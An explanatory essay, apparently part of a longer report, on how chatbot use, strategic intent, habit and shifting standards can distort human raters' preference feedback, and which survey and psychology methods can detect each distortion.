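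Comparing people who have used the chatbot with people who haven't requires assigning access at random. If a developer compared existing customers with non-customers instead, the customers would give higher ratings even if the chatbot had not changed anyone, because people who disliked it would have left.

Induced responses can go unnoticed in all four averages. If every plan opens with a compliment that adds 0.8 points, the 5.0 in the first cell includes those 0.8 points. To find them, the developer has to change the plans, for example by showing some raters the same plans without the compliment. Someone must still decide whether the compliment counts as quality, which is easy for a travel plan but harder for a chatbot meant to cheer people up.

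The closest real experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals. These participants changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

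Participants played again after learning that their decisions would not train anything. Those who had trained the AI earlier kept behaving differently, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as habit. A developer therefore can't measure how much of experienced raters' feedback is strategic by telling them that their ratings no longer count, because strategic feedback may continue as a trained response. The comparison needs people who never believed they were training anything.

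The change doesn't seem to require much calculation either. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals. They rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and later. So asking raters whether they had a plan might miss feedback that they would have given differently if nobody had mentioned training.

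### Learning, habit and changed standards

A month of use could have raised ratings by 1.5 points because users learned that the chatbot's train times are reliable, got into the habit of pressing high numbers, or came to want different things from a travel plan. The developer can start to separate these explanations by using plans of known quality. Staff check each plan and write a short report on which museums are open, which trains run and what everything costs. Raters in the uninformed groups then judge some plans with the report and others without it.

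When the report is shown, new and experienced users have the same facts about the plan. If this shrinks the gap between their ratings from 1.5 points to 1.0, the other 0.5 came from a difference in information and counts as learning. Experienced users should then be better than new users at telling sound plans from flawed ones without the report. If they aren't, they may have learned to trust the chatbot whether or not its plan is sound.

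A choice involving real money can help to divide the remaining 1.0. Each rater receives a €10 bonus and states the most they would pay for a similar plan for their own next trip. Software draws a random price, and the rater buys the plan at that price if it is no higher than their maximum. Raters do best by stating what the plan is worth to them, because a lower figure could make them miss a plan they want and a higher one could make them overpay.

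New users would pay €2 more for a plan they rate 1 point higher. With the report in view, experienced users would pay €1.20 more than new users, equivalent to 0.6 points. The other 0.4 points appear in their ratings but not in what they would pay.

| Part of the 1.5 | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.5 | Disappears when everyone has the same facts |
| Habit | 0.4 | Appears in ratings but not in payments |
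| Changed standards | 0.6 | Appears in both, even with the same facts |

The division is accurate only if €2 means as much to experienced users as to new ones and the report covers everything useful that a month of use could teach. People can also buy things out of habit, in which case some of the 0.6 belongs in the row above.

Paying for something doesn't prove that a choice is sincere. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool), participants gave up money to train an AI to be fair. A rater who wants more plans of a certain kind might likewise overpay for one, so the developer should run this test with people who have no reason to think their purchases will train the model.

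The 0.4 might not come from habit either. After a month of mostly good plans, users might rate a plan 7 that they would once have rated 6, even though they think it's no better. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied such changes for decades, along with the possibility that participants are trying to please whoever runs the study.

### Demand characteristics

Experienced users in the experiment may guess that the developer wants them to like the chatbot, and rate it kindly for that reason. Psychologists call the cues that allow such guesses demand characteristics, a term that comes from Martin Orne. According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, Orne was struck by how helpful participants were, and thought they played the "good subject" because they believed in science.

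Researchers can test whether participants adjust their responses to match a study's expected result by telling some of them what that result is. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests with 2,252 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some first read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual, others read that they were expected to give less, and the rest read neither.

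| Stated expectation | Thought the hypothesis was a large gift | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Give more | 57% | 35 cents |
| None | 14% | 32 cents |
| Give less | 7% | 31 cents |

The message changed what people believed about the study but did not significantly change how much they gave. The results were similar for a moral dilemma and for an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Measuring beliefs matters because if the message doesn't change them, finding no effect on behaviour proves little. Woodley and colleagues describe another study in which the message did not change what participants thought the hypothesis was.

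*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* found a somewhat larger effect. Across 252 results from 52 studies, responses shifted towards the stated hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with large differences between studies. With the standard deviation of 2 assumed above, that is about 0.4 points on the rating scale, which would matter beside a strategic part of 0.6. Most of those studies tested students in person. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five political experiments online with more than 12,000 participants, and neither subtle nor explicit cues about the hypothesis changed the results.

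People with something at stake may act against the hypothesis they think researchers hold. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games. Paid raters probably care less about a developer's hypothesis, so demand effects are unlikely to explain an exposure effect as large as 1.5 points. But these results are little evidence about strategic feedback, because someone who wouldn't give a stranger an extra 3 cents to please a psychologist may still reject an unfair offer to teach an AI to be fair.

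### Response shift and the then-test

Doctors have long had trouble comparing patients' answers about their quality of life from before and after an illness. A response shift occurs when the meaning of a person's answers changes between the two occasions. It can happen through recalibration (a 7 no longer means what it did), reprioritization (some things now matter more or less than before) or reconceptualization (the person now understands "quality of life" differently). Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, extend the idea from people's judgements of themselves to any subjective evaluation, including aesthetic judgements of art. The extended definition would also cover judgements of a chatbot's answers.

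Response shift overlaps with changed standards, but the difference matters for training. Recalibration alone can change a person's ratings without changing their opinion of any output. Reprioritization changes which outputs the person prefers, so a system trained on the new ratings would behave differently.

The then-test is a common way to look for recalibration. At the end of a study, patients answer the same questions twice, once about the present and once about how they were at the start. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, give the example of people who get used to the fatigue caused by chemotherapy. Looking back, they report that they were less tired beforehand than they said at the time. In invented numbers, a patient scores their fatigue as 4 before treatment and 6 afterwards, but now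 gives the earlier period a 2:

observed change = 6 − 4 = +2

recalibration = 2 − 4 = −2

adjusted change = 6 − 2 = +4

On this account, the patient's fatigue has increased by 4 points, but half of the increase was hidden because they had become used to being tired.

The then-test assumes that people apply the same standards to both questions at the end and that they accurately remember how they were at the start. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked both assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered, before and after radiotherapy. In 102 of 162 then-test answers, patients referred to a different period from the one they had originally described, or described their condition differently. One man, asked to recall the week before his first interview, instead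 described his life before the cancer diagnosis. For four of the five mental steps examined, patients' reasoning also differed more between the two sets of answers at the end than between the start and the end, although the then-test relies on the two sets at the end being more alike.

A memory error and a recalibration can produce the same then-test result. *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life* found that women remembered their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten scales. Their average score for carrying out everyday roles was 72 originally and 41 in recollection. The study treats this gap as the women underestimating how well they had been doing, but the then-test would count it as recalibration. People who have put a lot of effort into a treatment may also remember their starting condition as worse because they want the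 effort to have been worthwhile.

Developers can avoid the memory problem by having users rate old answers again, because a user can reread last January's travel plan, whereas a patient has to rate last January's fatigue from memory. The new rating could still reflect something the user has since learned, such as that the recommended hotel was excellent, so developers should use plans the user never followed and provide a checker's report with them.

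### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. King, Murray and colleagues introduced them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) to correct for differences in how people interpret the same question. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings should show differences in how people use the scale.

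A developer could use two old travel plans, one mediocre and one good, as anchors. Suppose a new user rates these 4 and 6 and gives a fresh plan a 5, while an experienced user rates the anchors 5 and 7 and the fresh plan 6. Both place the fresh plan halfway between the anchors, so the experienced user's extra point looks like a different use of the scale. If the experienced user had rated the anchors 4 and 6 and the fresh plan 6, the extra point would be specific to that plan. The untrained faces in the decoded neurofeedback experiment served a similar purpose.

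This correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people rate the anchors by the same standards they use for what is being studied. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the anchors in the same way. In *Slipping anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions using older people's ratings of physical and mental functioning in England. They rejected both, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found violations of both assumptions among older adults in eight African and Asian countries. Researchers still use the method but choose their descriptions carefully. The descriptions in *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* avoid naming diseases because general descriptions are thought to be safer.

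Vignettes have worked poorly for tracking change over time. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020), 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rated 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the same ones again three to six months later. Individuals often gave quite different ratings the second time, some higher and some lower, although average ratings changed significantly for only three vignettes. Correlations measuring the agreement between each person's two ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55. Correcting someone's answers with anchors that unstable could add more error than it removed. Patients also explained their ratings aloud, but their explanations did not reveal whether they had changed how they decided.

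Response consistency should be less of a problem with chatbots, because raters judge the anchors and the new outputs in the same role. Finding anchors whose ratings wouldn't shift with people's tastes is harder. If people come to love compliments after a month of use and the anchors contain compliments, the anchors' ratings will rise along with all the others. The correction will then mistake a real change in standards for a change in how people use the scale, and remove it. Anchors without compliments would avoid this, but their ratings would still shift if people's opinion of all travel plans changed.

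### Measurement invariance

Asking several questions about each output can reveal changes that a single rating hides. Suppose raters score a plan's accuracy, usefulness, clarity and pleasantness. A common statistical model treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × overall evaluation + error

The intercept is the question's starting level, and the loading is how strongly the answer depends on the person's overall evaluation. Measurement invariance means that both stay the same over time. If all four questions averaged 5 in January, and in June pleasantness averages 7 while the other three still average 5, the intercept for pleasantness has probably risen. If its loading has risen, pleasantness has become more closely tied to the overall evaluation, which researchers interpret as reprioritization.

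*Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* tested for response shifts in a health questionnaire that patients answered before and after cancer treatment. It found a shift in the answers to "Have you been a nervous person?" After treatment, patients reported less nervousness than their other answers about mental health would have predicted.

The method needs some questions whose meaning has not changed. If a user who has grown fond of the chatbot adds 1 point to all four answers, the model will show a better overall evaluation, because a real improvement would change the answers in the same way. A wrong model can also produce apparent shifts, for example if the questions measure two things and the model allows for only one.

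How often researchers find a response shift depends heavily on their method. Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, analysed 5,597 tests from 171 studies. After adjusting for other study features, they estimated the chance of finding a shift at 14% with models like the one above, 30% with the then-test and 50% with regression-based methods. The shifts averaged 0.30 standard deviations, but the analysis ignored their direction, so random error would also have pushed this average above zero.

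Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can prove that a change in meaning caused a shift, and recommend interviews as well. A researcher might show people their earlier and later answers and ask them to explain the difference. This works only when people can report their reasons, and the participants whose liking for faces had changed after brain training could not have explained why.

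### How developers check raters now

Most checks on the people who rate AI outputs are designed to catch carelessness. Gold questions are items with answers the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. They are good at exposing guesswork, since someone who guesses on ten two-option questions has only about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. They are much less useful for judging taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that raters' preferences really do differ, so there is no true label to check them against. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that it is unclear how rating quality relates to the resulting model's performance.

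Developers can work around the missing labels by choosing gold questions on which nearly everyone agrees, but such questions are usually easy. A rater who marks up short answers to encourage brevity will pass if the two answers in each question are about the same length. A more revealing question would pair a plain, accurate plan with a flattering one that sends people to a closed museum, and would give the rater the museum's opening hours. Choosing the flattering plan would show that flattery outweighs a known error for that rater, but not whether the rater had always felt that way.

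When there are no known answers, developers can check whether raters agree with each other. If several people independently prefer the same plan, their preference is probably not a random error. But agreement is misleading when the same influence has reached all the raters. Suppose real quality and each rater's private noise contribute equally to the variation in ratings. Any two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50, and each person's ratings have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Now suppose one chatbot has taught all the raters to like compliments, which are unrelated to quality, and this taste contributes as much variation as quality does. The correlation between raters rises to 0.67 while the correlation with quality falls to 0.58, so a developer who relied on agreement would wrongly conclude that the raters had improved.

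*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations, such as why someone had decided to get vaccinated. Five people labelled each quotation, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4 or another language model. In the main dataset, all five agreed with 8% of the labels GPT-4 suggested if they worked alone, and with 38% if software highlighted those labels in advance.

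GPT-4 looked much better when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Its average F1 score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone. The people who had seen the suggestions found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 19 of the 200 quotations, while those who had worked alone found it in 4.

Schroeder and colleagues also included check questions on which nearly all of an earlier group had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who did not. Timing would not have exposed the suggestions' influence either. People with suggestions from GPT-4 took longer over each quotation (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54), partly because they had an extra question to answer, and they also felt more confident.

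Some of the suggestions may have been right and taught people to do a difficult task better, but agreement can't show whether they did. The suggestions were also on the screen while people worked, so the experiment doesn't measure how much agreement would rise among people who had merely used the same chatbot for months. Peer-prediction payments have the same weakness.

Fresh raters, who have not used the model, would provide the left-hand column of the two-by-two table. In the invented experiment, a developer who relied on experienced raters would see a rating of 6.5 and would discover the 1.5-point gap only by asking fresh raters. But people who have avoided chatbots may differ from other users in many ways, and those who have used a competitor's chatbot may have acquired similar tastes. A better test would withhold a new version from a random group of users for a few months and compare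 their ratings with everyone else's. Fresh raters also lack what experienced users have learned, so their lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

Delayed review means asking the same person to judge an output again later. A compliment that raised the first rating may have less effect a week later, and a user who asked for travel advice will know after the trip whether the museum was open. A second rating can therefore reveal induced responses that fade and mistakes that experience exposes. It can't reveal a lasting change in the person's standards, and if they keep using the chatbot in the meantime, its influence may affect the second rating more than the first. There seems to be little published evidence on how well either fresh raters or delayed review works in preference training.

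### What each test can detect

No single test detects every way a response can depart from a person's own evaluation, so a developer has to choose tests based on what seems likely to have gone wrong. The table applies when each test's assumptions hold.

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tell only some raters that their ratings train the model | Strategic feedback | Habits, induced responses and changed standards |
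| Give a random group access to the model | The total effect of using it | Whether that effect is learning, habit or changed standards |
| Show the same output with and without a feature | Responses induced by that feature | Responses induced by features nobody thought to vary |
| Provide the facts needed to judge quality | Learning, and approval that depended on missing facts | Habits and changed standards |
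| Add a costly choice | Changes that affect ratings but not choices | Strategic choices, and whether a sincere preference is new |
| State the researchers' hypothesis to some raters | Attempts to please the researchers | Attempts to teach the model, and trained responses |
| Then-test | Recalibration | Changes in what people value |
| Anchoring vignettes | Changes in how people use the scale | Changes in standards that affect the anchors too |
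| Measurement invariance | Changes that affect some questions more than others | Changes that affect every question alike |
| Gold questions | Guessing and carelessness | Strategy or changed tastes on questions without a known answer |
| Agreement between raters | Random errors and unusual raters | Any influence that the raters share |
| Fresh raters | Effects of having used the model | Strategies and weaknesses that fresh raters share |
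| Delayed review | Induced responses that fade | Lasting changes in standards |
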